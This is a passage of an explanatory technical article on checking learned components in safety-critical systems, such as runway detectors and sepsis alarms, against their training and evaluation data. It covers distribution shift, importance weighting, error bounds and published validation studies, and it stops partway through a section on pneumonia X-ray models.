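# Checking learned components in safety-critical systems against their training and evaluation data

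## Learned components, their data and what conformance means

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as explicit rules. Examples include a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing and a hospital alarm that estimates from a patient's records whether sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is developing. Developers fit such a component to one collection of examples, score it on another, and then use it on data that did not exist when they built it. The score is evidence of how the component will perform in operation only to the extent that the evaluation examples match the data there. Conformance, for a learned component, means agreement within a stated tolerance between what engineers assumed or tested and what occurs in operation. It covers both the data and the component's behaviour on them.

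### Testing against a written specification

"Conformance" has a narrower meaning in ordinary software engineering. *Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines conformance testing as a check that an implementation meets the requirements of a standard or specification, and states that it is impossible without specified criteria. NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?* describes the procedure. Testers break the specification into simple assertions with testable consequences. For each assertion, they write a test that traces back to a statement in the specification and gives the expected result. They then run the product and record a pass or a fail. A fail proves non-conformance, but passes only raise confidence because testers can rarely try every case. For example, a page with thirteen fields and three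 possible inputs per field has 1,594,323 combinations.

Testers of a runway detector can write that the component shall find the runway, but they cannot break that requirement down into statements about pixel values. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, write that such a model has no requirements specification, and that it has no design specification because a training algorithm sets the parameters and engineers choose only the data and the training settings. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, treat the data as encoding the requirements. A system can therefore misbehave even when its code is correct, as *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out, and a code review will not reveal the fault.

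In practice, the remaining evidence is a score on held-out data. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, consider this insufficient for aviation, where the software standard DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification. It is hard to tell from a test score whether a network has learned the geometry of runways or relies on an accidental regularity in the pictures. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an anecdote about a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

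Requirements engineers have a compact notation for the problem, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) takes over from Zave and Jackson:

$$D, S \models R$$

Given domain assumptions $D$ about the environment, a machine that satisfies its specification $S$ should meet the requirements $R$. If $D$ is false, the machine may not meet $R$ even though $S$ looks correct. For a learned component, $D$ includes often unwritten assumptions about the training data and the operating environment. Much of checking conformance is finding and testing these assumptions.

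Some researchers replace the missing specification with a tolerance. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines an implementation as conforming to its design model if their outputs stay close over time, within one tolerance for timing and another for value. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a "perception contract", a function $M$ that assigns a set of permitted outputs to each state $x$ of a vehicle. The real perception module $h$ also depends on the environment $e$, and it satisfies the contract if $h(x,e)$ lies in $M(x)$ throughout a stated range of environments. Engineers can use the contract to prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane. But they can check whether the module satisfies the contract only on recorded inputs and outputs, so the proof still depends on how well those recordings represent real driving conditions.

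### Training, evaluation and operational data

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe how developers usually divide labelled examples. Developers fit the model's parameters to the training set. During training, they use a validation set to track progress and detect overfitting, where the model fits peculiarities of the training examples. After training, they measure performance once on a test set, because using it repeatedly during development makes the results unrealistically good. The validation and test sets are both evaluation data. Operational data are the inputs the model receives in use, mostly without correct answers attached. Software engineers use "validation" to mean an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs, and Ashmore and colleagues warn against confusing the two meanings.

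Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a runway detector using 6,410 training images of 22 runways, 1,458 validation images of 5 other runways and 2,212 test images of 79 more. They divided the images by runway because pictures of the same runway are nearly alike, so a random split would have passed information between the sets. All of these images are synthetic, whereas the operational data would be frames from a camera on a real aircraft.

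Inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ follow a distribution $p(x,y)$ in the development data and $q(x,y)$ in operation. The default assumption in machine learning is that $p = q$. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, list common ways it fails: the weather changes, a car has a different camera setup, hospitals follow different imaging protocols, or some classes become more frequent. Splitting one collection at random into training and test sets does not prevent this. Kuwajima and colleagues observe that such a split makes the two sets resemble each other but leaves their relation to the operational data unknown.

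Three simple kinds of change have names of their own. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the formulas; the examples are illustrations.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, with $q(x) \neq p(x)$ and $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. A detector trained on summer images receives images of runways among snow-covered fields. The correct answer for any given image is the same as before.
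- **Label shift** is a change in the frequency of the classes, with $q(y) \neq p(y)$ and $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. The share of patients with sepsis rises from 5% to 10%, while the records of septic patients look as they did before, and so do those of the others.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and correct answer, with $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ and $q(x) = p(x)$. A hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, and a record that counted as negative last year now counts as positive.

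Label shift can usually be detected from inputs alone, because $q(x) = \sum_y q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ and a new mix of classes brings a new mix of inputs. Pure concept shift can't be detected this way, because the distribution of inputs doesn't change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme example in which all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats while the pictures stay the same, so the pictures alone could not reveal the change. Real changes often combine several kinds of shift, and the literature names them inconsistently. "Concept drift", for example, sometimes means concept shift and sometimes means any change at all.

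### Declared conditions, familiar inputs and correct outputs

Three sets of inputs are easy to confuse. The operational design domain (ODD) contains the declared operating conditions under which the component should work. Dario and colleagues limit their detector's ODD to runways with distinctive markings that are fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must be inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the track, with a vertical path angle between −2.2° and −3.8° and a lateral angle of at most 4° to either side. The ODD also limits roll, pitch and yaw.

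The in-distribution domain contains the inputs that the training distribution would produce. Anything else is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

The model scope contains the inputs that one particular model handles correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

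where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs, $f(x)$ is the model's output and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer. A runway detector draws a box around the runway, and exact equality would be too strict for boxes. Dario and colleagues accept a box if the area it shares with the true box is at least 0.7 of the area the two cover together. An image with a missed runway or a false box counts as wrong. A second network trained on the same images would have a different scope. Nobody can list the scope in full, since that would take the correct answer for every possible image, so developers estimate it from samples.

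These sets do not coincide. In the runway data, the ODD and the original training set differed, since only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) lay inside the landing cone. Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training; otherwise the detector would have been trained on thousands of images from outside the declared conditions. The ODD also differs from the model scope. In the monitoring experiment, the detector mishandled about 20% of the test images, and most of these (15.6% of the test set) were inside the cone.

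A network can make errors on familiar inputs, and the clearest example comes from ordinary photographs. Guérin and colleagues took a network that sorts small images into ten classes and brightened the test images in steps. Accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804, then 0.552, then 0.379. The network therefore misclassified about 6% of the unaltered images, which were familiar inputs. It still classified most images correctly after the first increase in brightness, and it is hard to say whether those images are out-of-distribution (OOD) at all. A monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar would reject many correct outputs, and one that accepts everything familiar would miss the errors on the unaltered images. Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, which are more clearly defined than OOD inputs.

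The term "out-of-model-scope" has no settled definition. Valentin and colleagues apply it to an input when the network's internal features contain too little of the runway's structure, whether or not the output is correct. Guérin and colleagues define it only by whether the output is correct.

### What engineers can compare, and when

Engineers can check conformance by comparing data with the declared conditions, one data set with another, or behaviour in operation with behaviour in testing. The table applies each comparison to the runway detector.

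| Comparison | Before deployment | At runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Data with declared conditions | Check the position and attitude stored with each training and test image against the ODD | Check the aircraft's measured position and attitude before the image reaches the detector |
| One data set with another | Compare training images with test images, or either with recordings from trial flights | Compare incoming images with the training images, singly or in batches |
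| Behaviour in operation with behaviour in testing | Only record the reference: errors, confidence scores and internal features on test images | Compare the detector's outputs or internal features with that reference |

Only the last comparison has to wait until operation, but the other two need repeating then because operational data drift away from the test data over time. The last comparison is also the hardest to make directly, because the correct answer is available for every test image but not during a landing. A monitor therefore has to rely on signs of error, such as low confidence or a box that jumps between frames, which are available only after the detector has at least partly processed the image.

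Each comparison also misses some problems. A check against declared conditions covers only the conditions that someone recorded. The runway images had no weather information, so Dario and colleagues could test for the landing cone but not for fog. A comparison of input data, however sensitive, cannot detect pure concept shift or errors on familiar images.

### Why practitioners find data and monitors hard to specify

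All of this assumes that somebody has declared the conditions and set the tolerances. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about how this works in practice, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager, and were recruited from five companies in fields such as telecommunications, carmaking and industrial cameras. Two of the ten were academics with earlier industry experience. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups. The sample is small and company contacts proposed the candidates, so the study is good evidence that these difficulties occur but weak evidence of how common they are.

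Six interviewees said that they lacked requirements on the variety of the data or criteria for its completeness. One described a requirement that images shall contain a road, which didn't specify what properties the road should have. Another had instructions to collect data under "varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. A third wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Without clear requirements, teams select data by habit and experiment. Three interviewees attributed the problem to an unclear operational design domain (ODD), which leaves teams no basis for deriving the data.

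Kuwajima and colleagues propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Their example prescribes 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and sets a required performance for each condition. The model should recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles in daytime, and 85% of both at night. With such a specification, an engineer can count the images for each condition and find any shortfall. The percentages are invented, however, and the hard part is justifying real ones. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) cites recent surveys that still describe specifying training data as an open problem.

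Five interviewees in the study by Heyn and colleagues had trouble defining metrics and limits for a runtime monitor, particularly in working out what a confidence score implies about correctness. Four could treat the model only as a black box, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details. Engineers who cannot see inside a model cannot work out how it fails, so they cannot say what a monitor should look for. Computers in cars also have little processing power to spare, and one developer found that a second check lowered the rate of correct detections. That developer supplied five of the eight quotations on monitoring, so this part of the study relies heavily on one person's experience.

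The interviewees got little help from safety standards. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets failure rates for hardware but relies on the development process for software, and one interviewee pointed to a lack of guidance on whether data are representative. Companies often respond by setting no safety requirements for the model and putting a conventional monitor around it. One function developer objected that this shifts responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when both should contribute. Heyn and colleagues agree and recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two, which could make the monitors lighter and faster. The model's safety requirements would then lead to requirements on its training data.

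## How a difference in the data changes the error rate

Safety requirements for learned components often limit the error rate. But a runway detector, for example, makes more mistakes in some conditions than in others, so its overall error rate depends on how often each condition occurs. If those frequencies change, the rate can become several times higher even though the detector is unchanged.

### The error rate as a weighted average

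Suppose engineers sort all inputs into conditions that don't overlap, such as clear weather and fog. Condition $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the test data and a share $q_i$ of the operational data, and the component errs on a share $e_i$ of the inputs in that condition. The error rates in testing and in operation are then

$$R_p = \sum_i p_i e_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_q = \sum_i q_i e_i$$

A hypothetical runway detector must work in both clear weather and fog. It errs on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. Fog appears in 5% of its test images but in 40% of the images it receives at the airport where it is deployed.

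$$R_p = 0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%$$

$$R_q = 0.60 \times 1\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 8.6\%$$

The difference of 6.65 percentage points is the change in the share of fog (0.35) times the gap between the two error rates (19 points). If the detector erred equally often in both conditions, the share of fog would not affect the overall error rate. At an airport with less than 5% fog, the detector would have a lower error rate than it had in the test.

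The error rate within a condition can also change. Fog at the new airport may be denser than in the test images, and the detector may then err on 30% of foggy images there. That would add another 0.40 × 10 = 4 percentage points, bringing the overall error rate to 12.6%. Engineers could treat dense and light fog as separate conditions, but each would then contain fewer test images.

The conditions can also be the classes themselves. Houben and colleagues note that the overall error rate can change when the share of each class differs between training and test data. For example, a sepsis alarm might miss 20% of septic patients and go off falsely for 5% of the others. If the share of septic patients rises from 5% to 10%, the overall error rate rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%, but missed cases double from 1% to 2% of all patients. When one kind of error is more dangerous than another, the rate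 of each needs to be calculated separately.

Reliability engineers call the frequencies in operation the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) extends the sum by treating every possible input as its own condition. The probability of misclassification is then an integral over all inputs, with each misclassified input weighted by its probability of being the next to arrive. This definition is exact, but engineers have to estimate the profile from operational data, which is hard when the inputs are images with thousands of pixels.

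### Correcting a test score with importance weights

Engineers who know the new frequencies can correct the old test score without labelling new images. They multiply each test error by an importance weight, the ratio of its condition's frequency in operation to its frequency in the test data:

$$R_q = \sum_i p_i \,\frac{q_i}{p_i}\, e_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

In the example, each clear image has a weight of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and each foggy image has a weight of 0.40/0.05, or 8. Among 1,000 test images, the detector would make an average of 9.5 errors on the 950 clear ones and 10 on the 50 foggy ones. The weighted total is 0.63 × 9.5 + 8 × 10 = 86 errors per thousand, or 8.6%.

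Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, prove that weighted cross-validation gives an almost unbiased estimate of test error for any model and any training method. In cross-validation, developers repeatedly train on most of the labelled examples and test on the rest. The proof assumes that the weights are known and finite, and that the data differ only by covariate shift, meaning that the inputs are distributed differently but the correct answer for a given input stays the same. In one simulation, they fitted a straight line to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2, and used cross-validation to choose among 11 settings of the training method. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. Choosing the best setting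 each time would have given 0.069.

The correction costs precision, because 50 foggy images now account for 40% of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For the 1,000 test images, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,579, so the effective sample size is about 279. As a rule of thumb, the weighted score is about as precise as an unweighted score on 279 images from the new airport. The rule ignores where the errors lie, and in this example it overstates the precision. The weighted score depends mainly on the 20% error rate in fog, which is estimated from only 50 images and has a standard error of 5.7 points. That alone gives the weighted score a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for an unweighted score on 279 images from the new airport.

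A few very large weights can greatly inflate the variance of the result, as Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) warn in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. In a synthetic experiment in *KMM-CP* (2026), weights estimated with a classifier became extreme in regions that the development data barely cover, and the effective sample size fell.

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that adding features to weight by never raises the effective sample size in the limit of a large sample. Engineers who weight by weather alone need two ratios. If they also weight by time of day and runway surface, the effective sample size will stay the same or fall. But if they leave out time of day, and foggy nights are harder than foggy days and more common at the new airport, the error rate within "fog" will change and the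 corrected score will be biased.

One compromise is to soften the weights by raising each to a power between 0 and 1, as Sugiyama and colleagues do during training. Applying this to the fog score, with a power of one half and the weights rescaled to average 1, raises the effective sample size to about 804. But the estimate becomes 4.0%, less than half the true rate, and a stable figure that is too low is worse for a safety argument than an uncertain one.

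### Tests without failures, and conditions without tests

Safety engineers often have to bound a failure rate from tests in which nothing failed. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what a mismatch does to that bound. Their subject is the protection systems that shut down nuclear reactors. At the British power station Sizewell B, testers put such a system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. After $N$ failure-free tests in the right proportions, the upper bound on the failure probability at confidence $1-\alpha$ is about $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$. If the proportions in operation differ, it becomes

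$$\max_i \left(\frac{q_i}{n_i}\right) \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tests in condition $i$.

Suppose a better detector passed all 1,000 tests, 50 of them in fog. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on its error rate in operation is 0.3% if operation also has 5% fog, and 2.4% if it has 40%. In the second case, the 1,000 tests give the same bound as 125 tests with 40% fog, because 50 is 40% of 125. This number is lower than the effective sample size of 279 because the bound has to hold even if every remaining fault causes errors only in fog.

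Relatively few extra tests in the neglected condition can limit the increase in the bound. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, one of which received only six. If the share of that class rose by ten percentage points, the bound would rise from 0.1% to 4.0%. With 300 more tests in that class, the bound would reach only about 0.22% after the same shift.

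Neither method can correct for a condition that is missing from the test data. If the test set had no fog at all, the weight for fog would be 0.40/0, and there would be no foggy images to apply it to. Every clear image would have a weight of 0.60, so the corrected error rate would be 0.6%, which is lower than the detector's error rate in clear weather. The true rate would be 0.6% plus 0.40 times the unknown error rate in fog, so it could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem, because it would be the full 1,000 when all the weights are equal.

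Importance weighting therefore needs overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in operation must have some chance of occurring in the test data. In a footnote, Sugiyama and colleagues limit their method to regions with few samples and exclude regions with none. Engineers have to establish overlap separately, from knowledge of the operating conditions.

### A bound on the error in operation

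Importance weights require detailed knowledge of the new distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask for less and obtain an upper limit instead of an estimate. Their result is the classic bound in domain adaptation, the study of models that developers train on one distribution (the source) and use on another (the target). For a classifier $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers and comes from a class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all networks with a given architecture, it reads

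$$\varepsilon_q(h) \le \varepsilon_p(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p,q) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error rate in operation. The first term on the right, $\varepsilon_p(h)$, is the source error, which developers can estimate with an ordinary test set.

The second term measures the divergence between the two distributions of inputs. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on development data and at some rate on operational data. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. If operational images differ from test images only in ways that don't change how often any pair disagrees, the divergence is zero. Estimating it requires inputs from both distributions but no correct answers, and the full theorem adds a term for the limited size of these samples.

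The third term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of error rates in development and in operation that any single classifier in the class can achieve. A large $\lambda$ means that no classifier in the class does well in both, so a good test score is no reason to expect good performance in operation.

The proof compares $h$ with this best joint classifier, $h^*$. In operation, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ higher in operation than in development. In development, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

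The bound is loose in the fog example. If the class contains two detectors that disagree on exactly the foggy images, half the divergence is at least 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The bound is then at least 1.95% + 35% + $\lambda$, or about 37%, while the true error rate is 8.6%. The bound is this high because it must also hold for a detector that is perfect in clear weather and always wrong in fog.

The bound still helps explain errors, because it separates the effects of a poor model, unfamiliar inputs, and a task that has itself changed. Ben-David and colleagues tested this on Amazon product reviews, which a classifier had to label positive or negative. They trained a second classifier to tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another, and used its success to approximate the distance between the two. The distance correlated well with the loss from training on one type and testing on another.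 With books and DVDs as sources and clothing as the target, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing, so they present their curves as showing the shape of the error and not its size.

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) describes three obstacles to using the bound as a certificate. Estimating $\lambda$ requires the correct answers for inputs seen in operation, and with enough of those, developers could measure the error rate directly. Computing the divergence requires a search over all pairs of networks, which is intractable, and a partial search can only underestimate the divergence. The term for limited samples grows with the complexity of the class of networks and easily pushes the bound for a modern network above 100%.

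Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds of this kind and found none whose authors had computed the whole bound. They adapted four to neural networks and tested them on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under favourable conditions where covariate shift and overlap held by design. All four bounds exceeded 100%. They improved greatly when the researchers used part of the training data to choose a reference network, so that the bound depended on how far further training moved the final network from that reference. The tightest bound that needed no labels from operation used importance weighting, but it relied on exactly known weights. It also covers the average over networks scattered at random around the trained one, whereas an aircraft would carry a single network.

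More recent certificates are tighter but require data from the target distribution. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) certifies error limits for eight pretrained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a best limit of 23.1%. It also obtains meaningful limits on ImageNet-V2, a later collection whose distribution differs from ImageNet's. It computes each certificate from part of the target data, so developers could certify a detector this way only after collecting and labelling images from the new airport.

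### Changes that the inputs do not show

In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, concept shift can appear in $\lambda$ alone. If all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats, as in the earlier example, the divergence is zero. A classifier that was right on 95% of inputs is now right on 5%. Every classifier's error rates before and after the swap add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$.

A monitor cannot detect such a change from the inputs or from anything it computes from them. Any such quantity is a function $T(x)$, so its distribution stays the same as long as that of $x$ does. This includes the component's own outputs, confidence scores and internal features. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives this argument and tests it in two application areas. Under pure concept shift, each of its substitute measures, such as the distribution of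 scores and the disagreement between models, changed by exactly zero in every time window. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank company shares, proves that when only the relation between input and answer changes, no combination of input-based error scores detects the change better than chance.

Suppose a sepsis alarm is wrong about 5% of patients, and a new definition of sepsis reverses the correct answer for another 4%, whom the alarm had judged correctly, so the error rate rises to 9%. The hospital can detect this increase only by labeling some cases under the new definition. Among 400 such cases, it should expect about 36 errors instead of 20.

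According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), mixtures of concept shift and a change in the inputs are among the changes that can be detected without labels. However, detecting a change does not give the new error rate. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that unlabelled operational data determine a classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions made about the shift also fix the relation between input and correct answer. Without such assumptions, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

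A simplified alarm shows the difficulty. It goes off whenever a certain blood marker is high. In the development data, 10% of patients have sepsis, and the marker is high in 80% of them and in 10% of the others, so the alarm errs on 11% of patients. In operation, the share of patients with a high marker rises from 17% to 31%, and no diagnoses are available yet. There are at least two explanations:

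- Sepsis has become more common, and the marker behaves as before in each group (label shift). Then 30% of patients are septic, and the alarm errs on 13%.
- More patients have a high marker, and a high marker means the same for each patient as before (covariate shift). Then the alarm errs on 18%.

Both explanations fit the unlabelled records perfectly. An engineer who applies the correction for one kind of shift when the other has occurred will get the wrong error rate, even with unlimited data. To choose between the explanations, the engineer needs medical knowledge or some new diagnoses.

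### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is a property of the inputs that correlates with the correct answer in the development data but has no lasting connection to that answer. The roadside detector mentioned earlier relied on one, a game engine's texture. Garg and colleagues call such features spurious and model one simple kind of shift as a change in the share of examples that have them.

Training favours a shortcut whenever it predicts the development data better than the signs that stay reliable elsewhere. Imagine that 5% of patients at one hospital have sepsis, and that doctors order a particular blood test for 90% of them and for 5% of the other patients. An alarm that goes off whenever a doctor has ordered the test is wrong for 5.25% of patients. Another, based on temperature, pulse and breathing, is wrong for 7%. A training algorithm that minimises errors will select the first,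 which will also do better on a test set from the same hospital. At a second hospital, which orders the test for every patient on admission, the first alarm goes off for everyone and is wrong for the 95% who don't have sepsis. The second is still wrong for 7%. A real network combines many features, so its error rate would usually rise less sharply.

Splitting the development data at random can't reveal this, because the habit of the first hospital's doctors appears in both halves. The sum over conditions can reveal it if someone chooses the right conditions. Among patients for whom the order and the diagnosis disagree, the first alarm is always wrong. These patients make up 5.25% of patients at the first hospital and 95% at the second. But to count them separately, an engineer has to suspect the blood test and have a record of who ordered it.

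Sometimes the development data contains no cases that would reveal a problem. Test images from the game engine all have the engine's texture, so they cannot be used to test how the roadside detector would handle a roadside without it. Importance weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the data.

### Outputs that change the next inputs

The calculations so far leave out the component's influence on its own inputs. In a control system, this influence is part of the design. Ashmore and colleagues describe a loop in which the system monitors its surroundings, analyses the data, plans an action and executes it. The action changes the surroundings that the system monitors next. If a runway detector places the runway too far to the left, the autopilot steers left, and the next image shows the runway from an unusual angle. The detector may have seen few such images in training,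 which makes another error more likely.

Suppose the detector errs with probability 0.001 on each image while the aircraft follows the kind of path found in the development data, and a landing takes 100 images. If errors had no effect on later images, the expected number of errors per landing would be 0.1. In the worst case, a single error takes the aircraft so far off the usual path that the detector gets every remaining image wrong, and the expected number rises to about 4.9, or 49 times as many. For small error probabilities $\varepsilon$ and landings of $T$ images, the worst-case total grows roughly as $\varepsilon T^2/2$ instead of $\varepsilon T$, so a landing twice as long brings about four times as many errors.

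The expected number of errors is much lower, about 0.5, if the aircraft returns to its usual path after the detector misreads five images. Whether it recovers depends on the autopilot, the aircraft and the training data, which may or may not include images taken from off the path. A test on recorded images cannot show whether the aircraft would recover, because the detector's output did not affect the recorded aircraft's path. Testing this requires a simulator or a trial flight in which the detector's output steers the aircraft.

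Feedback also makes it harder to count independent tests. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* bases its failure probability on successive inputs being independent, and Bishop and Povyakalo's bound also requires independent tests. A reactor protection system can meet this requirement because operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so the software always starts from the same state. Successive images from one landing resemble each other, and when the detector is in the loop, they also depend on its earlier outputs. A thousand images from ten landings are therefore closer to ten independent tests than to a thousand.

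In a hospital, feedback can change the correct answers as well as the inputs. When a sepsis alarm goes off early and staff give antibiotics, some patients never develop sepsis, so their records appear to show a false alarm. The alarm therefore appears less accurate when staff respond more effectively. Ashmore and colleagues point out that developers can use data gathered in operation to train new models. A new alarm trained on these records without accounting for the treatment would learn that the early signs of sepsis are often harmless.

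## Measured failures when the data changed

Hospitals record a diagnosis for most patients, so researchers can later check a learned component's predictions against it. Several teams have tested a medical model both on patients like those in its development data and on different patients. For road vehicles, the public evidence is mostly recall reports and investigations, which describe failures but rarely give error rates.

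Most of the medical studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. A real fall means something else has changed too. The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, so halving every patient's estimated risk would leave it unchanged.

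### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external validations.

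Epic's test and the one in 2021 differed in more than their patients. A member of the research team says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis from billing codes alone, while the team used a different definition of its onset and timing. Part of the gap may therefore be concept shift. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input could be a shortcut, much like the blood test in the earlier example. These studies don't show how much each cause contributed.

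In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues measured it in live use during 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
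| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cut-off that catches 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model ranked patients about as well as Epic had reported at three sites, where AUCs were 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But all four health systems had fine-tuned the new model first, so the study doesn't show how it performs without fine-tuning. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of septic patients at each site because they met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that situation.

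The hospitals needed different cut-offs to catch the same share of septic patients. A cut-off score of 37 caught 60% at Emory, but Michigan needed a cut-off of 14. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more than 40% of the septic patients in the study. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that starts during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival, which would explain why the model did worse at Michigan and Oregon.

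The model's alerts could have inflated its measured performance, because staff saw them and the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture order and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt. However, a large effect is unlikely because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the hospitals introduced the model.

Definitions of sepsis still differ between studies. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) count a patient as septic when at least two signs of inflammation coincide with a diagnosis code for infection or a clinical note that mentions sepsis. Wong and colleagues require organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. AUCs from the two studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

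### Pneumonia on chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both combined. They tested each network on X-rays of new patients from both hospitals and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

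| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

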